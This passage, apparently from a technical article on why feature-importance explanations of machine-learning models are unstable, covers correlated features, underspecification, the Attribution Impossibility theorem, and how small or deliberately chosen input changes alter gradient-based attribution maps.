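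| Kumar and colleagues, share returns | Seed and training settings | 85 to 89 on its own scale | 52 to 60 on its own scale | None |
| Gan and colleagues, 26 tabular datasets | Training subset | Higher than for importances, on a different scale | Networks among the least stable methods | None; chance level depends on the number of features |
| Watson and colleagues, chest X-rays | Seed | Accuracy 75.7%, standard deviation 1.1 points | Consistency 0.33 | 1 for indistinguishable maps |
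| Gyawali and colleagues, digits and photographs | Starting weights | Not measured | No correlation between pixel importances | None |
| Claborne and colleagues, infected cells | Added noise features and starting weights | Test performance almost perfect with fixed layers of 128 units | Rank correlation fell as noise increased | Networks trained without added noise |

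## Finding the cause: correlated inputs and equally good models

If two input features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one, or any mixture of the two, and predict about equally well. The mixture it learns then depends on the sample or the seed. A regression with two features is the simplest model with this problem, and every quantity in it has a formula.

### Two nearly identical features

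Suppose an outcome depends on two features as

$$y = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + \epsilon.$$

The two features are like standardised readings from two thermometers in the same room. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation $\rho$ is 0.99. The noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 1$. An analyst fits the two weights by least squares to $n = 200$ examples.

The formulas are easiest to derive from the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the difference $t = x_1 - x_2$, which are uncorrelated. Any prediction can be rewritten in terms of them:

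$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = a\,s + b\,t, \qquad a = \frac{w_1+w_2}{2}, \quad b = \frac{w_1-w_2}{2}.$$

The variance of a fitted slope on an uncorrelated feature is about $\sigma^2$ divided by $n$ times the feature's variance. The sum has variance $2(1+\rho) = 3.98$ and the difference has variance $2(1-\rho) = 0.02$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n(1+\rho)} = 0.0013, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n(1-\rho)} = 0.25.$$

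The data therefore determine $a$ to within about 0.04, but $b$ only to within about 0.5. The first weight is $a + b$, so its variance is the total of the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{1}{200 \times 0.0199} = 0.25.$$

The fitted weight on the first thermometer has a standard error of 0.50, as large as the true weight. If the noise is normally distributed, the fitted weight is negative in about 16% of samples, and in those samples the analyst would report that a higher reading on the first thermometer lowers the outcome. If the features were uncorrelated, the standard error would be 0.07 and the weight would almost never be negative.

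The errors in the two weights largely cancel in the predictions. At an input with sum $s$ and difference $t$, the variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\left[\frac{s^2}{1+\rho} + \frac{t^2}{1-\rho}\right].$$

The average of $s^2$ over the data is $2(1+\rho)$, and the average of $t^2$ is $2(1-\rho)$. The correlation therefore cancels, and the mean squared prediction error due to estimation is $2\sigma^2/n = 0.01$. The typical error is the square root, 0.10, which is small compared with the noise and no larger than it would be with uncorrelated features.

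At the input $(1, -1)$, where the thermometers give opposite readings, $s = 0$ and $t = 2$. The variance there is 1 and the typical error is 1.0, ten times the average. A test set would not reveal this, because the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the set would not contain an input 14 standard deviations out.

### Explanation methods query inputs outside the data

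Predictions are stable where the data lie, but permutation importance needs the model's output elsewhere. Shuffling $x_1$ pairs each reading with one from a different moment, which raises the variance of the difference from 0.02 to 2. The output at these unrealistic inputs depends heavily on $b$, which the data barely determine. In the example, shuffling $x_1$ raises a model's expected squared error by

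$$2w_1\bigl[0.5 + \rho\,(0.5 - w_2)\bigr].$$

The table applies this to four models that the analyst might obtain from different samples. Each importance is the error after shuffling divided by the error before.

| Fitted weights | Expected squared error | Permutation importance of $x_1$ | Permutation importance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 1.005 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
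| 0 and 1 | 1.005 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.020 | 5.38 | 1.48 |

The difference between the two fitted weights has a standard error of 1.0, so about a third of samples give weights at least as far apart as 1 and 0, and about one in 20 gives weights at least as far apart as 1.5 and −0.5.

Input gradients have the same problem, even at an ordinary input. The gradient for $x_1$ measures how the prediction changes when the first reading changes and the second stays fixed, which rarely happens in the data. Here the gradient is the weight itself, and a SHAP value with random filling is proportional to it, so both are as unstable as the weight.

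### Underspecified models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that predict about equally well on held-out data from the same source. One example is a forecast made early in an epidemic, when infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately, so two pairs of values that fit equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

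D'Amour and colleagues' experiment on genetic data involves near-duplicate features like the thermometers. A polygenic risk score is a linear model that predicts a trait from many genetic variants. Some variants almost always occur together, so analysts commonly group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. Using the UK Biobank, a large health study, they built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each with a different set of representatives.

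All 1,000 scores had similar errors on British test participants. The errors varied far more on participants the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between a score's errors in the two groups was only 0.135. Representatives chosen by a standard software tool did slightly better than random ones in the British group but no better in the other. Each score would give a biologist a different list of variants, and the test error in the original population gives almost no reason to prefer one. A non-causal variant that occurs together with the causal one predicts just as well, but only in populations where the two still occur together.

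Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so even more solutions can be equally good. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and training fits only the output weights. When such networks are very large, two random draws of the first-layer weights give the same test error, but the learned functions differ nearly as much as that error allows. A small shift of all the inputs, chosen to harm one network, could triple its error and barely affect the other's. The shift moves the inputs in a direction where the training data do not determine the output, as with the input $(1,-1)$ in the regression.

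D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 75.9% and varied by only about 0.1 points. The seed also affected accuracy on pixelated images. This is only indirect evidence about feature importances, but explanation methods also alter the inputs, and copies that respond differently to pixelation may respond differently to a shuffled or deleted feature.

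Retraining does not expose every misleading feature importance. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading feature improves predictions on the training data, so that any accurate model has to use it. For example, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retrained copies would probably rely on the ink too, so its importance would be stable even though it reveals nothing about the disease.

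### Equal labels with unrelated gradients

A classifier's output can also vary without changing the label, because the label depends only on which side of the cutoff the output falls. Two classifiers can therefore assign the same labels but have unrelated gradients, as a theorem by Black and colleagues shows. A small example about loans illustrates how this works.

Imagine a bank that approves a loan whenever standardised income $x_1$ is above 0 and ignores debt $x_2$, which runs from −1 to 1. Debt can serve as the unrelated function. The construction shifts it up for approved applicants and down for the others:

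$$h(x) = \begin{cases} x_2 + 1.1 & \text{if } x_1 > 0,\\ x_2 - 1.1 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The output is positive for everyone the bank approves and negative for everyone else, so all the labels stay the same. But the slope is 0 for income and 1 for debt. An explanation based on input gradients would name debt as the only important feature, although income alone determines approval.

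The function jumps where income crosses 0. To make it continuous, Black and colleagues choose a small width $\varepsilon$ and multiply the output by $2d/\varepsilon$ wherever the distance $d$ to the boundary is below $\varepsilon/2$. The output then passes smoothly through zero, and the gradients change only within this strip. Each choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a slightly different classifier.

The theorem does not extend to every explanation method. Permutation importance based on the error rate is identical for both classifiers, because they give the same label to every possible input, including shuffled ones. In the loan example, shuffling debt would not change any label.

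Two networks with exactly the same output at every possible input must have the same gradients, but two networks with nearly equal outputs can have different gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(1000(x_1 - x_2))$ to a network's output changes it by at most 0.001, but wherever $x_1 = x_2$ it adds 1 to the slope for $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the slope for $x_2$. Integrated gradients from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the input $(1,1)$ change by the same amounts, because the whole path runs along $x_1 = x_2$. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a rapid oscillation, but the example shows that a nonzero bound on the difference in outputs, however small, does not by itself limit the difference in slopes.

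SHAP is safer in this respect because it compares outputs rather than slopes. If two networks' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ at every input that SHAP queries, then each expected output $v(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$ and each attribution by at most $2\delta$. For the ripple, the bound on each attribution's difference is 0.002. This guarantee requires the networks to agree this closely at the queried inputs, not just on the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies in the data, a network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ agree on every record, but SHAP with random filling gives all the credit to $x_1$ for the first network and to $x_2$ for the second.

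### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of features cannot have three desirable properties at once if the models it is meant to describe disagree. They call a ranking

- **faithful** to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for that feature is higher,
- **stable** if it is the same for every model, and
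- **complete** if it decides the order of every pair of features, with no ties.

"Faithful" is narrower here than usual. It requires only that the ranking match the importance scores, which may themselves misdescribe what the model computes.

To prove this, suppose one model relies more on income than on debt, and another relies more on debt. A complete ranking must place one input above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

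This core result assumes only that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It holds for any importance score and any type of model, and the proof-checking program Lean has verified it.

Swapping two inputs shows why such pairs of models are common. Suppose a model relies mainly on $x_1$, and we swap $x_1$ and $x_2$ in its input. If the two features play interchangeable roles in the data, the swapped model has the same expected loss but the opposite feature ranking. In the thermometer regression, the swap changes the weights from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

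The swap works just as well for uncorrelated features, although Caraker and colleagues present the theorem as a result about correlated ones. Correlation matters because it makes the order of more features doubtful. Suppose the true weights in the regression were 0.6 and 0.4. The difference between the fitted weights has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))}$, which is 0.1 for uncorrelated features and 1.0 for a correlation of 0.99. The fitted weights would be in the wrong order in 2% of samples without correlation and in 42% with it. Bringing the 42% down to 2.5% would take about 19,000 examples.

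### What the bounds and the definition of "stable" leave open

The paper also gives numerical bounds on how unevenly models treat correlated features, but these rest on much stronger assumptions. For gradient boosting, which adds small decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that the feature chosen first in a correlated group captures most of the shared signal. That feature's importance is then $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the others.

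At a correlation of 0.9, this formula predicts a ratio of 5.3. In the paper's simulations, the ratio of split counts was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 2.5 for trees of depth 10. Lean can check that a bound follows from its assumptions, but not whether real models satisfy those assumptions. Checking with Lean also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the assumptions. The paper gives no numerical bound for neural networks and argues only that the impossibility applies if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant.

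The theorem also uses an unusually strict definition of "stable". A ranking that changed in one retraining out of a million would not qualify, although most people would call it stable. Once two models disagree, the definition excludes every ranking that follows each model's own importances, so the conclusion comes almost directly from the assumption. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix that compares their result with Arrow's theorem about voting. They write that Arrow's theorem is much deeper because it allows the final ranking to depend on the votes and still proves an impossibility.

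However, a useless ranking can also satisfy the definition. Alphabetical order, for example, is perfectly stable and complete. An analyst can also avoid the contradiction by reporting interchangeable features as tied, or by averaging importances over many models, as the paper's DASH method does. The averaged importances don't describe any single model exactly.

In practice, it matters how often the order of two features reverses between retrained models, but the theorem does not give this rate. If the features are perfectly interchangeable, then by symmetry each comes first in half of the retrained models, so any fixed order is wrong for half of them. For other features, the rate has to be measured.

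### How often rankings reverse in practice

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one, they used XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, to train 20 models with different seeds, and computed each feature's mean absolute SHAP value on a fixed set of up to 500 records. They then compared these values within pairs of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority.

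By this standard, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable. These included 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

The 68% is the share of surveyed datasets with at least one unstable pair of features, even if both features ranked near the bottom of the list. A dataset with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, so it has many more chances to be counted than one with ten features. The paper's introduction describes the 68% as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, which the survey did not measure.

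Caraker and colleagues call the 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to detect a pair whose true reversal rate is just above 10%. But small samples also produce false alarms. They calculate that a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable. If a dataset had 50 independent pairs like this, the chance of counting at least one as unstable would be 98%. Real pairs are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but the 68% could still be too high or too low. The survey shows that order reversals among correlated features are common in boosted trees, but it provides little evidence about how often they affect the top of a list.

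For neural networks, the main evidence comes from one dataset, the Wisconsin breast cancer data. It has 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei. Of the 435 pairs of features, 380 (87%) passed the 10% threshold across 20 networks, compared with 162 (37%) across 50 XGBoost models. The perimeter and area of the largest nuclei have a correlation of 0.98. Their order of importance reversed in 40% of cases for the networks and 48% for XGBoost, close to the maximum of 50%.

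SHAP's own sampling explains little of this. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and repeated SHAP 20 times with different background records, only 47 pairs passed the threshold, and the order of perimeter and area never changed. A larger concern is that each seed in the main experiments came with a different split into training and test data. With the same split for every seed, the XGBoost figure fell from 37% to 23%. The 87% therefore probably overstates the effect of the seed, though the paper gives no corresponding figure for the networks. It also reports no accuracies alongside these results, so they do not show how stable the predictions were.

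Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge the sentiment of sentences, using five seeds. In ten test sentences, they compared how much attention (an internal weighting of the words) adjacent words received. Which word received more was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, whether training lasted for one pass through the data or three. With only five models, one that orders a pair differently is enough to exceed the 10% threshold. Attention is also not an attribution, and they treat this result as preliminary.

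### Whether conditional SHAP avoids the problem

SHAP with correlated filling, also called conditional SHAP, avoids unrealistic inputs such as $(1,-1)$. Caraker and colleagues prove that its rankings still have the same problem when two features have equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure. Swapping the features again gives an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order.

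Their experiment on this question is less informative. It used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which uses random filling, and they caution that this is not a definitive test of conditional SHAP. Two of their tables also conflict. At a correlation of 0.9, with true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order reversed 48% of the time in one table and never in the other, so the experiment cannot establish how different two effects must be for their ranking to become reliable.

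The thermometer regression gives a clearer answer. If the features are normally distributed, the conditional SHAP value of $x_1$ is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(w_1 + \rho w_2)\,x_1 + \tfrac12 w_1(x_1 - \rho x_2).$$

The last term is usually small because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost equal, so the score is close to $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)\,x_1$, which depends on the well-determined sum of the weights. For the model with weights 1 and 0, the mean absolute scores of the two features are 0.41 and 0.39, compared with 0.80 and 0 under random filling.

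The scores are now stable, although their order still reverses for the model with weights 0 and 1. A reader who saw 0.41 next to 0.39 would be unlikely to treat the order as important. However, $x_2$ now gets almost half of the credit in a model that ignores it.

### Checks for an importance list

An analyst can start by looking for features that could replace one another. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping features whose correlation is above 0.5 or below -0.5. In the Taiwanese credit data, 29 pairs of features meet this threshold, and the correlation between monthly bill amounts reaches 0.95.

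Pairwise correlations can miss a feature that several others determine jointly. For example, the total of ten independent amounts with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.32 with each amount, although the ten together determine it exactly. To catch such cases, the analyst can predict each feature from all the others and record $R^2$, the share of its variance that they explain. In a linear regression, this redundancy multiplies the variance of the feature's weight by $1/(1-R^2)$, which is 50 for each thermometer.

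A high correlation between two inputs is a reason to test whether their order of importance is stable, but it does not prove that the order is unstable. In a set of 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important as credit history length, and Caraker and colleagues found no instability in their order.

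Next, the analyst measures the importance of each group as a whole. For permutation importance, this means shuffling all the features in a group together, so that each record receives a realistic combination of values from another record. In the thermometer regression, this raises the expected squared error by $1.99\,(w_1 + w_2)$, which depends only on the sum of the weights. The four models in the table above have group importances between 2.95 and 2.99, although the importances of their individual features range from 1.00 to 5.38.

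If the group's importance stays the same across retrained networks while the importance of its members changes, redundancy within the group explains the instability. The analyst can then make a claim about the group but not about a single member. If the group's importance changes too, there is another cause. For example, several groups may be interchangeable, or the networks may have trained too briefly. For the seizure networks of Black and colleagues, grouping successive readings into short stretches of time would show whether the networks relied on different parts of the recording or only on different readings close together.

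SHAP attributions in a group need to be added for each case before taking absolute values. Under random filling, the mean absolute values in the model with weights 1.5 and −0.5 are 1.2 and 0.4, which total 1.6, while the total in the model with equal weights is 0.8. Adding the signed attributions first gives 0.8 for both models, consistent with their nearly identical predictions.

For any two features whose order matters, the analyst can compare the gap between their scores with its spread across retrained networks. Let $\bar D$ be the average difference between the two importances and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. If the differences are roughly normal, the share of retrained networks that reverse the average order is about

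$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\bar D|}{\hat\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of half the spread gives 31%, a gap equal to the spread gives 16%, and a gap of twice the spread gives 2%. If the networks trained on overlapping subsets of one dataset, the spread is too small and needs the correction for overlap first.

Caraker and colleagues compared this formula's predictions with the observed reversal rates for 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. For gaps between 0.5 and 1 times the spread, the predicted and observed rates were both 23%. For gaps below 0.5 times the spread, the formula overestimated the rate, predicting 40% when the observed rate was 18%. All 228 pairs with gaps above 1.96 times the spread had reversal rates below 5%.

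They also recommend a significance test that multiplies the ratio of gap to spread by $\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of models, and they treat a result above 1.96 as a sign of a stable ranking. The test shows only that the average importances differ. With five models, a result of 1.96 means the gap is 0.88 times the spread, and about one retrained model in five would still reverse the order. With 100 models, it means the gap is 0.2 times the spread, and 42% would.

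## Small noise on the input of a trained network

Explanations can also differ when the network stays the same and its input changes slightly. Two photographs of the same tissue contain different camera noise, and an applicant may round their income on one form but not another. A trained network usually makes almost the same prediction for both versions. Its attributions can differ much more, because many explanation methods measure slopes, and a function's slope can change quickly where its value hardly changes.

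### Why slopes change more than outputs

Let $\delta$ be a small change to the input $x$. To a first approximation,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta,\qquad \nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the list of input gradients and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, this time with respect to the inputs rather than the weights. The gradient determines how far the output moves, and the Hessian determines how far the gradient moves. A network can have a moderate gradient and a very large Hessian.

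The function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so its graph looks like a straight line. Its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by only 0.003, but it changes the slope from 11 to −9. Going by the input gradient, the feature strongly raises the output at one point and strongly lowers it at the other. A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $k$ adds up to $a$ to the output, $ak$ to the slope and $ak^2$ to the second derivative, which here means 0.01, 10 and 10,000. (The two approximations are accurate only for much smaller moves than this one. Over a longer move, the change in slope is the second derivative added up along the whole path.)

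Integrated gradients would hardly change in this example. With a single feature, the slopes between the baseline and the input add up to the difference in output, which changes by 0.003. With several features, the total is just as stable, but how it is divided among them can change.

In a ReLU network, the slope is constant within each region of the input space, so the Hessian there is zero. At the border between two regions, where a hidden unit switches on or off, the output is continuous but the slope jumps. The loan network from the section on fitted weights shows the effect:

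$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2)$$

For an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.99, both units are active, and the slopes are 7 for income and 1 for debt. If the debt is 1.01 instead, the first unit switches off, and the slopes become 1 for income and 4 for debt. The output rises only from 4.49 to 4.54, yet debt replaces income as the most important feature. Large networks have many borders where a unit switches on or off. According to *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020), the gradient of a ReLU network usually keeps its direction only in an extremely small neighbourhood of the input.

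SHAP is partly protected against small input noise, as it was against the differences between two networks with nearly equal outputs, because it compares outputs rather than slopes. If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$ and the background records stay the same, an input change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ moves each SHAP value by at most $2L\lVert\delta\rVert$. In the loan network, $L$ is 7.1, so a change of 0.02 in debt can move a SHAP value by at most about 0.28. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) studies guarantees of this kind for methods that hide features from the model. These guarantees help little if $L$ is very large, as it may be in a deep network.

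### Measuring the change near one input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a score for how quickly attributions change around an input. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions at $x$, the score is the largest ratio

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

over all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$. A function is locally Lipschitz if this ratio has an upper limit near each point. In the ripple example, the move from 0 to 0.00314 gives a ratio of about 6,400. In the loan network, the slopes change by 6.7 over a distance of 0.02, which gives 335, but halving the distance across the border doubles the ratio. For the raw gradients of a ReLU network there is therefore no upper limit near a border, and an estimate depends on how close to one the search happens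 to get. Sarpong and Commey include an upper limit on this ratio among the properties that researchers have proposed for attribution methods, and report that raw gradients lack it in practice.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no threshold for an acceptable ratio and use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, because doubling every attribution doubles the ratio without changing the ranking of the features.

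Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added random noise to a handwritten digit and explained an image network's predictions. The predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. Two of the least stable methods were occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. This may be surprising, because both methods compare outputs instead of using gradients. The researchers attributed LIME's sensitivity to its sparse maps, which score whole patches of the image. LIME and SHAP also have sampling noise, which is magnified when the change in the explanation is divided by a tiny distance between inputs. In the experiments on tabular data, the models were mostly random forests, whose outputs jump at every split, so the guarantee for functions with limited slope does not apply.

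In another test, they searched for the small change to a photograph of a dog that would alter its gradient map the most. The network still recognised a bull mastiff, with a probability of 0.7307 instead of 0.7308, but the new map looked very different. The test used a single image and a deliberately chosen change, so it doesn't show that small changes usually have this effect.

### Random and deliberately chosen changes to images

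Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, compared the two kinds of change directly. They used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with SqueezeNet, a small pretrained image network, and CIFAR-10 photographs with their own network, which was 73% accurate. They explained the predictions with input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the image's score and a reference image's score back through the layers. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual 0-to-255 scale, so that the altered image looked the same to a person.

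The random changes moved each pixel value up or down at random, all by the same amount. With changes of 8 steps, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after had less than 30% in common on average, for all three methods. Two random lists of 1,000 pixels would share about 2%, since the images have roughly 50,000 pixels. The rank correlation over all pixels also fell.

These results make the maps look less stable than they would seem to a viewer, because the overlap counts a shift from one pixel to the next as a complete change, as with neighbouring readings in the seizure recordings. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues write that random changes altered small patches of the maps but did not substantially change their overall shape. A claim about a single pixel would not hold under this noise, but a claim about the region that contains it might.

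For the deliberately chosen changes, they altered each image in up to 300 small steps, moving the pixel values at each step in the direction that would make the explanation differ most from the original. They kept the most different version that the network still gave its original label. One variant lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew importance towards a chosen region. The second derivative of a ReLU is zero almost everywhere, so they used a smooth substitute to calculate each step, then tested the finished image on the original network.

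The first two variants lowered the top-1,000 overlap and the rank correlation far more than random changes did, without significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb. In one picture of a lorry, the third variant moved the most important region to a cloud above the lorry, and the network still labelled the picture correctly.

Explanations that rank influential training examples instead of pixels showed the same contrast. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, random changes to the input lowered the rank correlation between the original and new rankings to about 0.8. Deliberately chosen changes left the two rankings essentially uncorrelated.

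Ghorbani and colleagues explain why choosing the change makes such a difference with a single unit, $g(w\cdot x)$. A change $\delta$ alters each of its slopes by a fraction

$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta.$$

Suppose the weight vector $w$ has length 1 and each of $p$ input values changes by $\epsilon$, giving a total change $\delta$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and $w\cdot\delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size. If each sign matches the sign of its weight, the contributions add up to as much as $\epsilon\sqrt p$. Matching the signs can therefore make the change about 390 times as effective as random signs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but only about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32. This fits the finding that maps for CIFAR-10 were harder to disturb.

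The single unit cannot explain why the rankings change, because all its slopes change by the same fraction and so keep their order. Changing the order takes several units that respond differently, as in the loan network. In the single unit, the direction of input change that most affects the slopes is also the one that most affects the output. In deeper networks, these two directions can be nearly at right angles, so an input change can alter the explanation while barely affecting the prediction.

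### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a small change can even produce an explanation of one's choice. They took a picture of a dog and a target map, such as the explanation for a picture of a cat, and adjusted the dog picture to minimise

$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi_{\text{target}}\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert^2.$$

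Here $f$ is the vector of all class outputs. The first term moves the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs close to their original values. The experiment used VGG-16, a standard image network, and 100 images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its label, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. One of the resulting maps showed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

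Their explanation is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short distance. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, moving 0.016 along the edge turns the perpendicular by about 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most the maximum curvature times the distance along the surface. In a ReLU network the surface has kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound doesn't limit how far the gradient can turn.

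The proof covers gradients, for moves that leave the output exactly the same. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) extends it to moves that change the output. Along any path, the gradient changes by at most the Hessian's largest size times the path's length. In the ripple example, this limit is 10,000 × 0.00314, or about 31, and the actual change is 20.

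### Whether ordinary noise matters

Worst-case results, which come from deliberately chosen input changes, are a poor estimate of everyday instability. In an image with 150,000 values, camera noise is very unlikely to fall by chance in the direction that disturbs an explanation most. Worst-case results matter when someone has a motive to manipulate an explanation, as an applicant or a lender might.

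Ordinary noise can still change attributions a lot. In a 2020 study mainly about protecting explanations from manipulation, Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, weak enough that accuracy fell only mildly. The table shows the average correlation between the attribution maps for the original and noisy images, for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. The last column is for a network trained with three measures to reduce curvature, explained at the end of this section.

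| Explanation method | Network without the measures | Network with all three |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The first column probably exaggerates the problem for a typical network. This one was trained without a penalty on large weights, which many training recipes include, and adding a moderate penalty made its gradients steadier. The most stable methods are also not necessarily the best. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes slopes back through the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation uses fixed rules to pass the score back. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which many methods of this family failed a basic check because their maps changed too little when researchers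 altered the network's weights. A map that depends little on the network will be stable under noise but explain little about it.

Results for newer image networks are mixed. Many of these networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues applied 13 explanation methods to 1,000 photographs, using an older convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven networks with transformer components. For each photograph, they recorded the largest change in the explanation map across three slightly altered copies. Lower scores in the table mean more stable maps.

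| Explanation method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Grad-CAM (scores for coarse regions) | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| RISE (outputs with random parts hidden) | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

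Input gradients were much less stable on ViT-B/16, an early vision transformer, than on ResNet-50. They were about as stable on two of the other transformer-type networks as on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM was stable on Swin-B but not on EfficientViT-B2. A stability result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same explanation method.

Some of the averages are unreliable. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the Grad-CAM test on ViT-B/16 with different software and 100 images, the average was 0.27 instead of 1.94. In the same repeat, the average for Grad-CAM++, a variant, was 18, but the median was only 2, because some images had extremely high scores, up to 523. Analysts running such a test should report the median and the worst cases as well as the average.

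The benchmark also does not report how far the predictions moved, so it cannot show that the maps changed more than the outputs. *DAVE* (2026) found that, under random noise, the output probabilities of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, changed more than those of a newer design, DeiT-III. Some of the instability in ViT-B/16's maps may therefore accompany less stable predictions.

RISE scores low throughout the table, perhaps partly because its maps spread importance almost evenly over the image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that a less noisy, more stable map may still be unfaithful to the network. It also notes that these tests take a lot of computation. Comparing integrated gradients on 50 noisy copies of each of 100 images, with 200 steps per map, takes a million passes through the network.

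On tabular data, the analyst has to choose a realistic amount of noise for each feature, such as the rounding error in a reported income. Small noise makes no sense for a category like housing type. For a dataset of criminal defendants with categorical features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead compared the explanations for pairs of similar real cases.

### Whether attributions should stay the same

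If the network behaves differently at two inputs, a correct explanation must differ too. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that this applies to their own results. An input gradient correctly measures the network's slope at one point, both before and after the input changes. The gradient maps differ because the slopes differ, so the fragility is a property of the network rather than the explanation method.

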